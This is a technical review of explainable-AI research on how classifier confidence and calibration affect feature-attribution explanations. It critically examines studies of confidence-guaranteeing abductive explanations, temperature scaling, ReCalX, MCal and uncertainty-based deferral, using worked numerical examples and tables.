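The explanations matched the model's confidence more closely, but they agreed with human choices about as well as before. On film reviews, agreement rose by no more than the variation between training runs. Atanasova and colleagues conjecture that, of the three properties they trained for, confidence indication is the least related to choosing the sentences a person would choose. Training the model to give similar explanations when some words are masked raised agreement more, to 79.4 on MultiRC.

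The effect is small partly because training can close the gap by changing the model's confidence as well as its explanation. For one film review, the model selected the same sentence with and without the extra training, but its prediction went from 99% negative to 99% positive, which was correct. The sentence therefore couldn't have helped a reader tell the right prediction from the wrong one.

The extra training may still have helped on MultiRC, where the researchers believe it taught the model to rely more on the passage. When they gave the model only the question and answer, it scored 59.4 without the extra training and 49.7 with it. But when they trained models without any human-selected sentences, the extra training raised agreement from 50.0 to 60.0 on film reviews and lowered it from 34.8 to 25.4 on MultiRC.

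### Explanations that guarantee the class

Logic offers a different kind of explanation, one that a program can prove correct. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. "Minimal" means that the guarantee fails if any feature is left out of the set.

Suppose a model has the score $3a+2b+c+d$, where each feature is +1 or −1 and a score of zero or more means the positive class. An input with all four features at +1 has a score of 7. If we fix $a$ and $c$ at +1, the lowest possible score is 3 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 1, when $b$ and $d$ are both −1, so $a$ and $c$ guarantee the positive class. Neither is enough alone, since the score can fall to −1 with only $a$ fixed and to −5 with only $c$ fixed. Together, $a$ and $c$ are therefore an abductive explanation, but other sets of features also guarantee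 the class.

| Features fixed at +1 | Lowest possible score | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, $c$ | 1 | 73% |
| $b$, $c$, $d$ | 1 | 73% |
| $a$, $b$ | 3 | 95% |
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 5 | 99.3% |
| $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ | 7 | 99.9% |

The model's confidence on the original input is 99.9%, but the explanation "$a$ and $c$ are +1" guarantees only that it is at least 73%. The same explanation is also correct for the input with $b$ and $d$ at −1, where the confidence is 73%. A reader who sees only the explanation can't tell which of the two inputs it came from. An attribution from a baseline of zero would give the features values of 3, 2, 1 and 1 for the original input, and the reader could add these up to get the score.

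*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) addresses this by requiring the explanation to guarantee a minimum confidence as well as the class. In the example, requiring at least half of the original score means the lowest possible score must be at least 3.5. Fixing $a$ and $b$ is no longer enough, because it guarantees only 3. Fixing $a$, $b$ and $c$ guarantees 5, so the explanation needs three features instead of two.

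Their method works on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees to get a score in log-odds. It translates each path through a tree into a logical rule, such as "if age is below 25, this tree outputs −2". It starts with all features fixed, then tries to free them one at a time. Each time, a solver finds the lowest score that the free features could produce, or the highest if the prediction is the negative class. If this worst case still meets the required confidence, the feature stays free. Otherwise the method fixes it again.

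One pass through the features is enough, because freeing another feature can never improve the worst case. But the order matters. In the example with no confidence requirement, trying to free $a$ first leaves $b$, $c$ and $d$ as the explanation, while starting with $d$ and then $c$ leaves $a$ and $b$, which is shorter and has a stronger guarantee. A "minimal" set has no redundant features, but it may not be the smallest possible set.

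### The price of a stronger guarantee

Chagas and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets: MAGIC, Adult, Mushroom and Spambase. For each, they explained 100 randomly chosen examples from each of the two classes, first with ordinary abductive explanations and then with explanations that required 25%, 50% or 75% of the original score. The table gives averages for the positive class, with and without the 50% requirement.

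| Dataset | Features in the data | Model's confidence | Ordinary guarantee | Ordinary length | Guarantee at 50% | Length at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10 | 84% | 59% | 3.52 | 77% | 4.38 |
| Adult | 14 | 87% | 58% | 4.86 | 79% | 5.60 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 99% | 62% | 3.30 | 97% | 6.03 |
| Spambase | 57 | 92% | 52% | 13.25 | 83% | 17.45 |

Ordinary explanations guaranteed far less confidence than the model had. On Spambase, the model's average confidence was 92%, but the average guarantee was 52%, barely enough to preserve the predicted class. Results were similar for the negative class except on Mushroom, where the ordinary guarantee was 83%.

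Chagas and colleagues describe the extra length as modest. On Adult, they report that guaranteed confidence rose by about 0.21 while length increased by less than 6%, but this percentage is a share of the 14 features in the data. The explanations grew from 4.86 to 5.60 features, or about 15%. By the same measure, they grew by 24% on MAGIC, 32% on Spambase and 83% on Mushroom.

A stronger guarantee can also require different features. The model assigned one person in the Adult data to the positive class with 98% confidence. The ordinary explanation had five features, including occupation and age, and guaranteed 51% confidence. Requiring half of the original score gave an explanation with six features and a guarantee of 89%. It left out occupation and age and added marital status, weekly working hours and capital losses.

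Sometimes an explanation of the same length gave a stronger guarantee. The researchers found one for 34% of the negative examples in MAGIC and 34% of the positive ones in Spambase, but for only 1% of the positive ones in Mushroom. Ordinary explanations are therefore weak partly because of which minimal set the search happens to find, as with $a$ and $c$ in the example.

A reader who knows the guarantee and the requirement can work out a range for the model's confidence from the new explanations. When an explanation must preserve at least half of the score, a guarantee of 89%, or 2.09 in log-odds, means that the original score was between 2.09 and 4.18, so the model's confidence was between 89% and about 98.5%. The list of features alone still doesn't show this. Raising the requirement to the full score would give the exact confidence, but the explanation would often have to include nearly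 every feature.

The guarantees may also be too pessimistic. The worst case covers every combination of values for the free features, including combinations that no real person or email has. A 51% guarantee might come from a person who is listed as a husband but has never married. Ruling out impossible combinations could produce stronger guarantees without adding features, though someone would have to specify which ones those are.

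Chagas and colleagues didn't test whether these explanations help people or expose wrong predictions. A guarantee of 89% is about the model's own confidence, so a wrong answer can have the same guarantee if the model is overconfident. The explanations may also be too long, since one for Spambase with the 50% requirement has about 17 conditions. A counterfactual can explain confidence more briefly by describing a small change to the input that would have made the model less sure. Other researchers have tested counterfactuals of this kind on people.

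## Calibration: changing the confidence and watching the explanation

Comparing confident predictions with unsure ones means comparing different inputs, which may also differ in lesion size or other ways that affect the explanation. Temperature scaling allows a cleaner test. Researchers explain a prediction, divide the model's class scores by a constant, and explain the same prediction again. The input, the model's weights, the predicted class and the accuracy on the original inputs all stay the same. Any change in the explanation must therefore come from the change in the probabilities or from randomness in the explanation method.

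For some methods, recalibrating the model can't change the explanation in any important way. If SHAP explains the log-odds, dividing the class scores by 2 halves every attribution and leaves their ranking unchanged. Grad-CAM behaves similarly on a single network that gives each finding its own probability, like those in the chest X-ray studies. A new temperature multiplies the whole map by a constant, and rescaling the map to its own range removes that constant. The correlation that Saporta and colleagues found between confidence and overlap is therefore unlikely to be an effect of calibration. Recalibration is more likely to affect methods that mask parts of the input and record the probability, because the probability doesn't change in proportion to the class scores.

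### An early experiment on photographs

In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) tested five combinations of network and dataset: VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of food, ResNet32 on CIFAR-100, ResNet50 on the food photographs, and EfficientNet on photographs of birds. The networks' calibration errors ranged from 7% to 20%, and temperature scaling reduced them to between 2% and 5%.

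The researchers compared four explanation methods. Two were plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. The third, RISE, covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the probability high. The fourth, Meaningful Perturbation, searches for a small mask that makes the probability collapse. It minimises

$$\lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(m)+f_c(x\odot m),$$

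where the mask $m$ is 1 for pixels it keeps and 0 for pixels it removes, $\mathrm{TV}(m)$ measures how ragged the mask is, and $f_c$ is the probability of the predicted class on the masked image. The constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the penalties for large and ragged masks.

Calibration improved the maps from RISE and Meaningful Perturbation but made little difference to the faithfulness of the gradient methods. Scafarto and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation, but left them out because calibration hardly affected them. The evidence for their advice to calibrate a model before explaining it therefore comes mainly from RISE and Meaningful Perturbation.

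They measured faithfulness with a deletion test that blurs the most important pixels first. Meaningful Perturbation was already the most faithful method and improved the most. The share of images on which an explanation beat a random deletion order also rose in all but one combination of model and method.

To measure visual coherence, the researchers split each map into bright and dark areas and added up the lengths of the boundaries between them, so a speckled map scores worse than one with a single patch. Calibration reduced this total about tenfold for Meaningful Perturbation. It also made that method's maps much more stable under slight noise, which the researchers tested on 150 CIFAR-100 images. Calibration had no clear effect on the stability of most other methods, and RISE remained the least stable.

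The most convincing result comes from varying the temperature. For Meaningful Perturbation on two CIFAR-100 networks, the deletion area was smallest at the temperature that calibrated the network. It grew when the network was overconfident or underconfident, so softer probabilities were not always better.

Still, calibration may have helped partly by standing in for tuning the method's settings. When a network is extremely confident, removing a few pixels barely lowers the probability, so the penalties in the formula dominate the search. A higher temperature makes the probability fall sooner as pixels are removed. Scafarto and colleagues hadn't tuned the settings, and they suggest calibration as a remedy where tuning isn't practical. A well-tuned version of the method might gain less from calibration.

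Dirichlet calibration, which mixes the log-probabilities of the different classes, had a larger effect than temperature scaling. But it can change the predicted class as well as the confidence, so its effect can't be attributed to confidence alone.

### Why masked inputs cause trouble

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so a network's output on it may be badly wrong. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes. LIME explanations based on such images were indistinguishable from random ones.

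Calibrating a model on intact images doesn't necessarily fix this, as Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, showed. They consider methods that combine the outputs for masked inputs in fixed proportions. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ ways to choose which ones to keep, and the attributions are

$$\phi(x)=A\,\vartheta(x),$$

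where $\vartheta(x)$ lists the model's outputs for all those choices and $A$ holds the weights. SHAP and LIME both fit this description. An error in any output therefore passes into the attributions, multiplied by its weight.

Take a two-class model and an image divided into three regions, A, B and C. The formula for SHAP values gives

$$\phi_A-\phi_B=\tfrac12\big[f(A)-f(B)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(AC)-f(BC)\big],$$

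where $f(AC)$ is the probability when only A and C are visible. Suppose the model is calibrated when one region is hidden but overconfident when two are. Fitting a temperature for the heavier masking gives $T=4$.

| Visible regions | Log-odds | Original probability | Recalibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 95.3% | 67.9% |
| B | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| A and C | 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| B and C | 3 | 95.3% | 95.3% |

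With the original probabilities, A's attribution is higher than B's by ½(0.453 − 0.222) = 0.12. After recalibration, the difference is ½(0.179 − 0.222) = −0.02, so B ranks first. A had ranked first because of the model's 95% confidence in A alone, but outputs with that confidence are right only about 68% of the time.

Ordinary temperature scaling couldn't have corrected this ranking. It uses one temperature for both levels of masking, and because "A" and "B and C" have the same log-odds, their probabilities then cancel out of the formula and A stays ahead. The ranking changes only because the two levels need different temperatures.

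### What the theory establishes

Decker and colleagues first analyse global importance, which describes what a feature contributes across a whole dataset. Let $v(S)$ be how much the model's average log loss falls when it sees only the features in $S$ instead of none. They show that

$$v(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y\|f_\emptyset)+I(f_S;Y)-\mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

The first term is the mismatch between the true class frequencies and the model's output when everything is masked. It is the same for every $S$, so it doesn't affect comparisons. The second is the information the output contains about the true class when only $S$ is unmasked. The third is the calibration error on those masked inputs, measured as the extra log loss caused by wrong probabilities.

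For instance, two features might each give the model 0.30 units of information. If the calibration error is 0.02 when only the first is visible and 0.20 when only the second is, their measured contributions are 0.28 and 0.10, each added to the same first term. The second feature looks much less useful, though the model's output contains as much information about the class with either feature.

The result for individual predictions is much weaker. Let $\phi^*(x)$ be the attributions the model would get if it were perfectly calibrated at every choice of mask, and let $\mathrm{CE}_{\max}$ be its largest calibration error over those choices. For methods with bounded weights, Decker and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

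$$\frac1d\lVert\phi(x)-\phi^*(x)\rVert_2^2\le 2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max}+\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}.$$

At 95% probability, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the second term alone is 4.9. SHAP values computed from probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so the left side cannot exceed 4. The bound would therefore hold at that probability for any model, however badly calibrated. The bound is compatible with the claim that calibration matters for a single explanation, but support for that claim has to come from experiments.

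### A temperature for each level of masking

Decker and colleagues' remedy, ReCalX, fits several temperatures instead of one. It divides the possible levels of masking into equal ranges, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each range, it takes labelled validation examples, masks random features, and finds the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the results. When an explanation method later asks for the model's output on a masked input, ReCalX counts the missing features and applies the temperature for that range:

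$$f(x,S)_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T(S)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T(S)}},$$

where $z_k$ is the model's score for class $k$ on the masked input and $T(S)$ is the chosen temperature.

For each range, the experiments applied ten random masks to each of 200 validation examples, giving 2,000 samples. Using more than ten ranges brought little further improvement. Dividing by the temperature loses no information, because anyone who knows the temperature can reverse it.

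The researchers tested four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. One of them, SigLIP, classifies images by comparing them with written class names. The table gives each model's largest calibration error across all masking levels when masked pixels are black. On this scale, an output of 95.3% that is right 67.9% of the time, as in the example above, would have an error of about 0.38.

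| Model | No calibration | One temperature from intact images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling made the vision transformer worse. This could happen if the network were slightly underconfident on intact images, because a temperature that corrects for that would make its probabilities on masked images even more extreme. Decker and colleagues also tried two kinds of network on four tabular datasets, and a temperature fitted on complete rows increased the largest error in seven of the eight cases. ReCalX reduced it in all eight, by between 7% and 92%. Scafarto and colleagues' advice to calibrate can therefore backfire if the calibration uses only ordinary inputs.

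Most models became less well calibrated as more of the input was masked, but ResNet50's calibration was worst at low levels of masking. A rule that lowered confidence in proportion to the masked area would therefore have failed for ResNet50.

### Errors that no temperature can correct

Temperature scaling can lower a network's confidence in a wrong prediction on a masked image, but it can't reverse the prediction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan on which a network correctly detects a tumour. Masking irrelevant areas flips the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. If the scores on the masked scan are 2 for healthy and 1 for tumour, a very high temperature brings both probabilities close to 50%, but "healthy" still has the higher one.

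Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, replaces each list of class scores $z$ with $Wz+b$. It fits the matrix $W$ and the constants $b$ so that the corrected output on a masked input matches the class the model predicted for the intact input. For example, adding 1.5 to the tumour score would restore that class. They report that MCal reduced the skew in predicted classes more effectively than temperature scaling across eight medical datasets covering images, text and tables.

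With its extra power, MCal may learn to compensate for a real loss of evidence as well as for the effects of masking, because the target during fitting remains "tumour" even when a random mask covers the tumour.

Whether recalibration with methods such as MCal and ReCalX is appropriate depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. The original network gave A alone a probability of 95%, so an explanation that ranks A first correctly describes how the network responds to masked images. Recalibration is inappropriate if the goal is to record that behaviour. But nobody deploys the network on images with most of their pixels missing. If masking is only a way to estimate what the model learns from each region, it is reasonable to correct outputs that the masking itself distorts.

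### Better explanations or better scores

The largest gains that Scafarto and colleagues reported depend partly on a deletion test, which is computed from the probabilities that calibration changes. They divided each deletion curve by its starting value to correct for this, but that doesn't fully remove the dependence. Input A in the earlier toy model has log-odds of 6. Deleting the top-ranked feature lowers these to 3, and the probability retains 95.5% of its starting value. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, so the same deletion lowers them from 3 to 1.5 and the probability retains 85.8%. The larger drop makes the same explanation look more faithful.

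Scafarto and colleagues checked that random deletion orders gave similar curves before and after calibration, which suggests that the distortion was small on average. It could still be larger for a good order, which removes the evidence faster. Scoring both maps on the same version of the network would have resolved this. Deletion tests also rely on altered images, and *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) names the resulting shift away from the training data as a major concern. Recalibration may therefore improve the test as well as the explanation.

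Decker and colleagues measured robustness by changing the input slightly and recording how much the attributions changed. Averaged over 200 ImageNet photographs, ReCalX lowered this sensitivity by between 3% and 23% for all four networks, three explanation methods and two kinds of masking. For an approximate version of SHAP on DenseNet121 with black masks, for example, it fell from 1.465 to 1.125. The largest changes in the attributions also shrank, although in one case only from 0.777 to 0.776. But as with the stability test on the toy model, a score that doesn't correct for the size of the attributions can improve just because a higher temperature shrinks them.

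Their retraining test avoids the problem. They ranked the columns of a dataset by average SHAP value, removed the top ones, trained a new network on the rest, and measured how much its loss rose. On an electricity dataset, removing the three columns that ranked highest after ReCalX raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the three that ranked highest before. Where the two rankings differed on the other datasets, removing the top columns from the ReCalX ranking also raised the loss more. The temperature of the original network can't affect the loss of a new one, so the rankings themselves must have improved by this measure.

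However, the test measures which columns are useful for the task, which may differ from what the original network used. If that network ignored an informative column, a faithful explanation would rank that column low and score badly. The test also gives one result for a whole dataset, not for individual predictions.

An earlier workshop paper by the same three researchers, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), uses two measures of plausibility that don't involve probabilities either. One is the rank correlation between the attributions and the parts of a photograph that people consider important. The other is the share of positive attribution inside a box around the labelled object. The table shows the results for SHAP on 200 photographs per test.

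| Model | Agreement with people before | Agreement with people after | Share in box before | Share in box after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.164 | 0.240 | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT | 0.126 | 0.172 | 33.5% | 34.9% |
| SigLIP | 0.196 | 0.221 | 45.5% | 47.9% |

LIME also improved on both measures, but by less. All the changes were improvements, so the benefit of recalibration is probably not just an effect of probability-based scores. But the explanations remained poor by these measures. More than half of the positive attribution was still outside the box for every model, and agreement with people was weak even for the best model. The gain in faithfulness to the original network is less certain than the gain in plausibility, because the measures that avoid probabilities don't test faithfulness directly.

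### Confident predictions may still have worse explanations

Recalibration could improve every explanation and still leave confident predictions with worse explanations than unsure ones. For example, it might raise the average explanation score from 0.5 to 0.6 for a model's confident predictions and from 0.7 to 0.8 for its unsure ones. Neither Scafarto and colleagues nor Decker and colleagues compared the two groups, so their results are compatible with a positive relation between confidence and explanation quality, a negative one or none.

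The networks in the earlier experiment were overconfident, so the temperatures that calibrated them lowered the confidence of every prediction, and the better explanations came with lower confidence. Lower confidence doesn't always improve explanations, though, since making the networks underconfident also increased the deletion area.

Whatever temperature is chosen, this design is limited because temperature scaling changes the network's confidence without changing the image. When a network is 95% sure of one X-ray and 60% sure of another, the difference usually reflects something in the images, such as a clear lesion in one and a faint shadow in the other. Scaling the 95% down to 80% leaves the lesion just as clear. The design therefore isolates the effect of the number, but a radiologist who sees a high or low number wants to know about the evidence behind it.

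She also gets no direct help with errors, because the network makes the same errors at any temperature. Recalibration might make the explanations of wrong predictions easier to recognise, but these experiments didn't test this. For that, researchers have to compare cases in which the model has learned different amounts, because dividing its scores by a constant doesn't change what it has learned.

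## Tabular data: unstable explanations where the model lacks knowledge

When a model has learned from few examples similar to an input, its behaviour there is partly accidental, so a small change to the input could alter the explanation much more than if the model had seen many such examples. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested this idea, mostly on tables of numbers. They found that explanations were less stable where their measure of epistemic uncertainty was high. But for the model they used most, that measure is probably nearly the same as ordinary confidence.

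Their motive was partly to save computation. LIME runs the model on thousands of altered inputs to explain one prediction, while a rough estimate of uncertainty takes about 50 runs. If the estimate could predict which explanations will be poor, users could identify them without computing them first.

### The experiment

The four tabular datasets were Wine Quality (6,497 wines rated high or low), Dry Bean (seven varieties), Rice (two varieties) and Ecoli (336 proteins, sorted by their location in the cell). The researchers trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a small neural network and two kinds of boosted trees on each dataset. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, here 100. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and two methods that average gradient-based attributions over noisy copies of the input.

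Mikriukov and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance of a class's probability across the members of an ensemble. For the random forest, the members were its trees. For logistic regression, they trained 20 versions on resampled data, and for the neural network they used MC dropout, which runs one network 50 times with different units switched off at random. For the boosted trees, they used the uncertainty of a random forest trained on the same data. They acknowledge that this substitute may mislead where the two models have different boundaries between classes.

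To measure stability, they added noise to an input, ranked the features by the absolute size of their attributions before and after, and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $C$ the number of pairs of features that keep their order and $D$ the number that swap. Rice has seven features and so 21 pairs. If noise reverses three of them, $\tau$ is (18 − 3)/21 = 0.71.

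This score ignores some changes that a user would care about. A feature whose attribution flips from +3 to −3 keeps its rank, although it now counts against the prediction. The score can also miss changes in the size of attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that grouping numerical features into ranges barely changed SHAP and LIME rankings but materially changed the sizes of the attributions, while the model's accuracy stayed the same.

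### Noise affects both measurements

The main result is a strong negative correlation between uncertainty and stability in nearly every combination of dataset, model and method. For each combination, the researchers took up to 100 test inputs, added noise at several levels, and correlated the average uncertainty at each level with the average stability. A correlation of −1 therefore means only that average uncertainty rose and average stability fell each time the noise increased.

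This can happen even if uncertain predictions have the better explanations. Here is a made-up example with two predictions.

| Noise | Uncertainty of A | Stability of A | Uncertainty of B | Stability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Average uncertainty rises from 0.15 to 0.35 and average stability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so their correlation across noise levels is −1. But B is both more uncertain and more stable than A at every level, so anyone who chose the explanation with lower uncertainty would get the less stable one.

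The small number of noise levels also makes extreme correlations likely by chance. One of the deliberate attacks on the neural network had only three strengths. With three points and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, and two unrelated lists would give −1 one time in six.

The result on images has the same weakness. Mikriukov and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell healthy tomato leaves from leaves with either of two diseases, then added noise at seven levels to 100 photographs. The correlation between uncertainty and the similarity of the heat maps was −1.0 for both explanation methods. This shows only that average uncertainty and average similarity moved steadily in opposite directions as noise increased, though they describe it as evidence that the relation extends beyond tables. They give only a few examples of individual photographs. Heat maps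 of low-uncertainty leaves kept a similarity above 0.47 under the heaviest noise, compared with about 0.3 for high-uncertainty leaves.

### Comparing individual predictions

A second experiment does compare predictions with one another. The researchers measured the random forest's uncertainty before adding any noise and divided the test inputs for Wine, Dry Bean and Rice into three equal groups by uncertainty. They drew 50 inputs from each group, explained them with SHAP, and added the same amounts of noise to each group. On all three datasets and at all three noise levels, explanations were most stable for the low-uncertainty group, somewhat less stable for the medium group, and much less stable for the high group.

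This is the study's best evidence, because the groups received the same noise, so noise can't explain the difference between them. The evidence covers one type of model, one explanation method and one type of noise, and it doesn't show why the groups differ.

One possible reason is that the attributions differ in size. Suppose one prediction's three features have attributions of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another's have 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Noise that shifts each attribution by up to 0.015 can reverse the top two features of the second prediction but not of the first. SHAP values sum to the difference between a prediction and the model's average output, so predictions far from that average tend to have larger attributions. Their feature rankings may therefore be more stable even if the model has not learned more about inputs of that kind.

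### Larger shifts and better explanations

Mikriukov and colleagues also conclude that explanations of low-uncertainty predictions are more faithful. They took the one to five features that SHAP ranked highest, replaced them with typical values, and measured the squared change in the model's log-odds. The change was much larger for low-uncertainty predictions than for high-uncertainty ones.

The researchers chose log-odds to avoid the compression of probabilities near 100%, but as the toy model showed, confident predictions usually drop more on that scale even when all the explanations are correct. Squaring the change widens the gap, so if one prediction rests on half as much evidence as another, its squared change is a quarter of the size. The researchers compared the groups with a random sample of predictions, but did not also remove random features from the same predictions, which would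 have shown how much of the difference was due to SHAP's ranking.

In another test, they added columns of random numbers to each dataset, retrained the models, and measured how much of the total absolute attribution went to the original columns. This share was higher for low-uncertainty predictions. But a faithful explanation has to show when a model wrongly relies on a random column, so the result is better evidence that the model used sounder features for those predictions than that the explanations were better.

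Even that conclusion needs some caution, because the original columns' share can be higher for one prediction just because they supply more evidence, even if the model relies on noise equally in both. If the random columns contribute 0.5 to every prediction and the original columns contribute 6 to one and 1 to another, the original columns' share is 92% for the first and 67% for the second.

### Withholding the most uncertain explanations

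To test whether uncertainty is useful in practice, the researchers simulated deferral by withholding the explanations of the most uncertain cases. This can be done before computing an explanation, whereas rejecting cases on a learned score of explanation quality requires computing it first. From each dataset, they took 500 inputs at ten noise levels, giving 5,000 cases. The table shows the average stability of all explanations and of those left after withholding the most uncertain half.

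| Dataset | Random forest with SHAP, all | Random forest with SHAP, half kept | Neural network with LIME, all | Neural network with LIME, half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Dry Bean | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

The gains are substantial for the random forest on Dry Bean and Rice. For the neural network on Wine, stability fell slightly at each step, from 0.747 to 0.729, 0.725 and 0.722, as Mikriukov and colleagues withheld 30%, 50% and 70% of the explanations, though they call the result nearly constant. They attribute the weak results on Wine to noisy labels, since the ratings are subjective. Relative to its average, the random forest's uncertainty also varied much less between wines than between beans or grains of rice.

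They also counted an explanation as stable if its $\tau$ was at least 0.7, and report that nearly all the explanations they kept for Dry Bean and Rice were stable. These figures need to be compared with the share that were stable before any deferral, which can be calculated from the reported precision (the share of kept explanations that were stable) and recall (the share of stable explanations that were kept). For Wine, precision was 73.5% and recall 57.0% with half the cases kept, so about 65% of explanations were stable before deferral (0.735 × 0.5/0.570). The share among the withheld cases can be calculated from the same figures.

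| Dataset | Stable among all | Stable among half kept | Stable among half withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 65% | 73.5% | 55% |
| Dry Bean | 81% | 99.6% | 63% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 75% |

So on all three datasets, most of the withheld explanations were stable. Withholding only the most uncertain tenth works better for Dry Bean, where about 89% of those explanations were unstable. On Wine, about 38% of them were unstable, barely more than the 35% among all cases.

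The researchers computed uncertainty on the noisy inputs and pooled all ten noise levels. Heavy noise can both raise a case's uncertainty and make its explanation less stable, so part of the gain may come from filtering out the noisiest inputs. Separate results for each noise level would show how much of the gain remains without this effect.

Deferral also halves the computation, but withholding half the explanations at random would do the same. The researchers also propose explaining every prediction and using a more compute-intensive method for the uncertain ones. They didn't test whether that method would improve those explanations.

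A more basic drawback is that deferral would withhold explanations for many of the predictions that someone trying to catch mistakes most needs to check, because uncertain predictions are usually wrong more often than confident ones.

### Disagreement between trees and ordinary confidence

The random forest's uncertainty has a simple relation to its confidence. Suppose there are two classes and each tree votes 1 or 0. Let $v_m$ be the vote of tree $m$ out of $M$, and $p$ the average vote, which is also the forest's probability. Since $0^2=0$ and $1^2=1$, squaring a vote doesn't change it, and the variance of the votes is

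$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m^2-p^2=p-p^2=p(1-p).$$

If 93 of 100 trees vote for the same class, the variance is 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.065, whatever the input. If 60 do, it is 0.24. The variance always falls as confidence rises, so withholding the predictions with the highest variance means withholding those with the lowest confidence.

Real trees can also output fractions. A tree sorts inputs into final groups, called leaves, and outputs the share of training examples in the leaf that belong to each class. If tree $m$ outputs $q_m$, the variance becomes

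$$\mathrm{Var}(q)=p(1-p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}q_m(1-q_m).$$

The variance can now differ between predictions with the same confidence. The forest's probability is 70% if every tree outputs 70%, and also if 70 trees output 1 and 30 output 0, but the variance is zero in the first case and 0.21 in the second. However, the trees in this study could grow up to 15 levels deep, and trees that deep tend to have many leaves containing only one class. Their outputs are then mostly 0 or 1, so the variance is close to $p(1-p)$.

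Since the subtracted term can't be negative, $p(1-p)$ is also an upper limit on the variance. A forest that is 99% confident can't have a variance above 0.0099, even for an input unlike anything in its training data.

The neural network's uncertainty also depends on its confidence. The variance of the probability is roughly $[p(1-p)]^2$ times the variance of the log-odds, where $p(1-p)$ is the same factor that shrinks the gradients of confident predictions. If the log-odds vary equally across the 50 runs for two inputs, one at 50% and one at 99%, the measured uncertainty will be about 640 times as large for the input at 50%.

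Some measures account for how many examples a tree has seen. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, add one imaginary example of each class to every leaf. A leaf with a single positive example gives a probability of 2/3, while one with 98 positive examples gives 99%. However, if every tree outputs 2/3, the trees agree perfectly, so the paper's entropy formula would attribute all of the uncertainty to data noise and none to lack of knowledge, even though the cause was a shortage of examples.

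Mikriukov and colleagues didn't compare their measure with the simplest alternative, the model's own probability. Their results for the random forest may therefore mean that explanation quality, at least as measured by stability, rose with the model's confidence.

### Confident predictions with unstable explanations

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and input, and tested whether the differences between runs varied with the model's confidence, measured by its predicted probability. Predictions with a probability between 40% and 60% generally had less consistent explanations than those above 90% or below 10%. But the feature rankings for confident predictions sometimes differed between runs as much as random rankings would, or more. On the GMSC credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions were less consistent than those of uncertain ones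 for several types of model.

According to the paper, the explanations were unstable because the attributions were so small that tiny fluctuations could reorder the features. A confident prediction can have small attributions when it is close to the model's average output. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants a 7% probability of default on average. For an applicant at 3%, the SHAP values add up to −0.04, while for one at 50% they add up to 0.43. The model is much more confident about the first applicant, but the total divided among the features is much smaller.

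*Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) gives an example where one class is sandwiched between two regions of another. Near a boundary between the classes, LIME's attributions change considerably with the width of the area it samples around the input, while far from a boundary they stay the same. Since confidence is usually low near a boundary, this would make explanations of low-confidence predictions less stable.

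An input near a boundary may still have a stable explanation. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) found that the nearest point on the boundary has the most influence on a LIME explanation. It proposes that the explanation will be stable if the second-nearest point is much further away. So an input close to a single boundary could have low confidence but a stable explanation, while an input further out but about equally far from two boundaries could have a less stable one.

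### Confident predictions far from the training data

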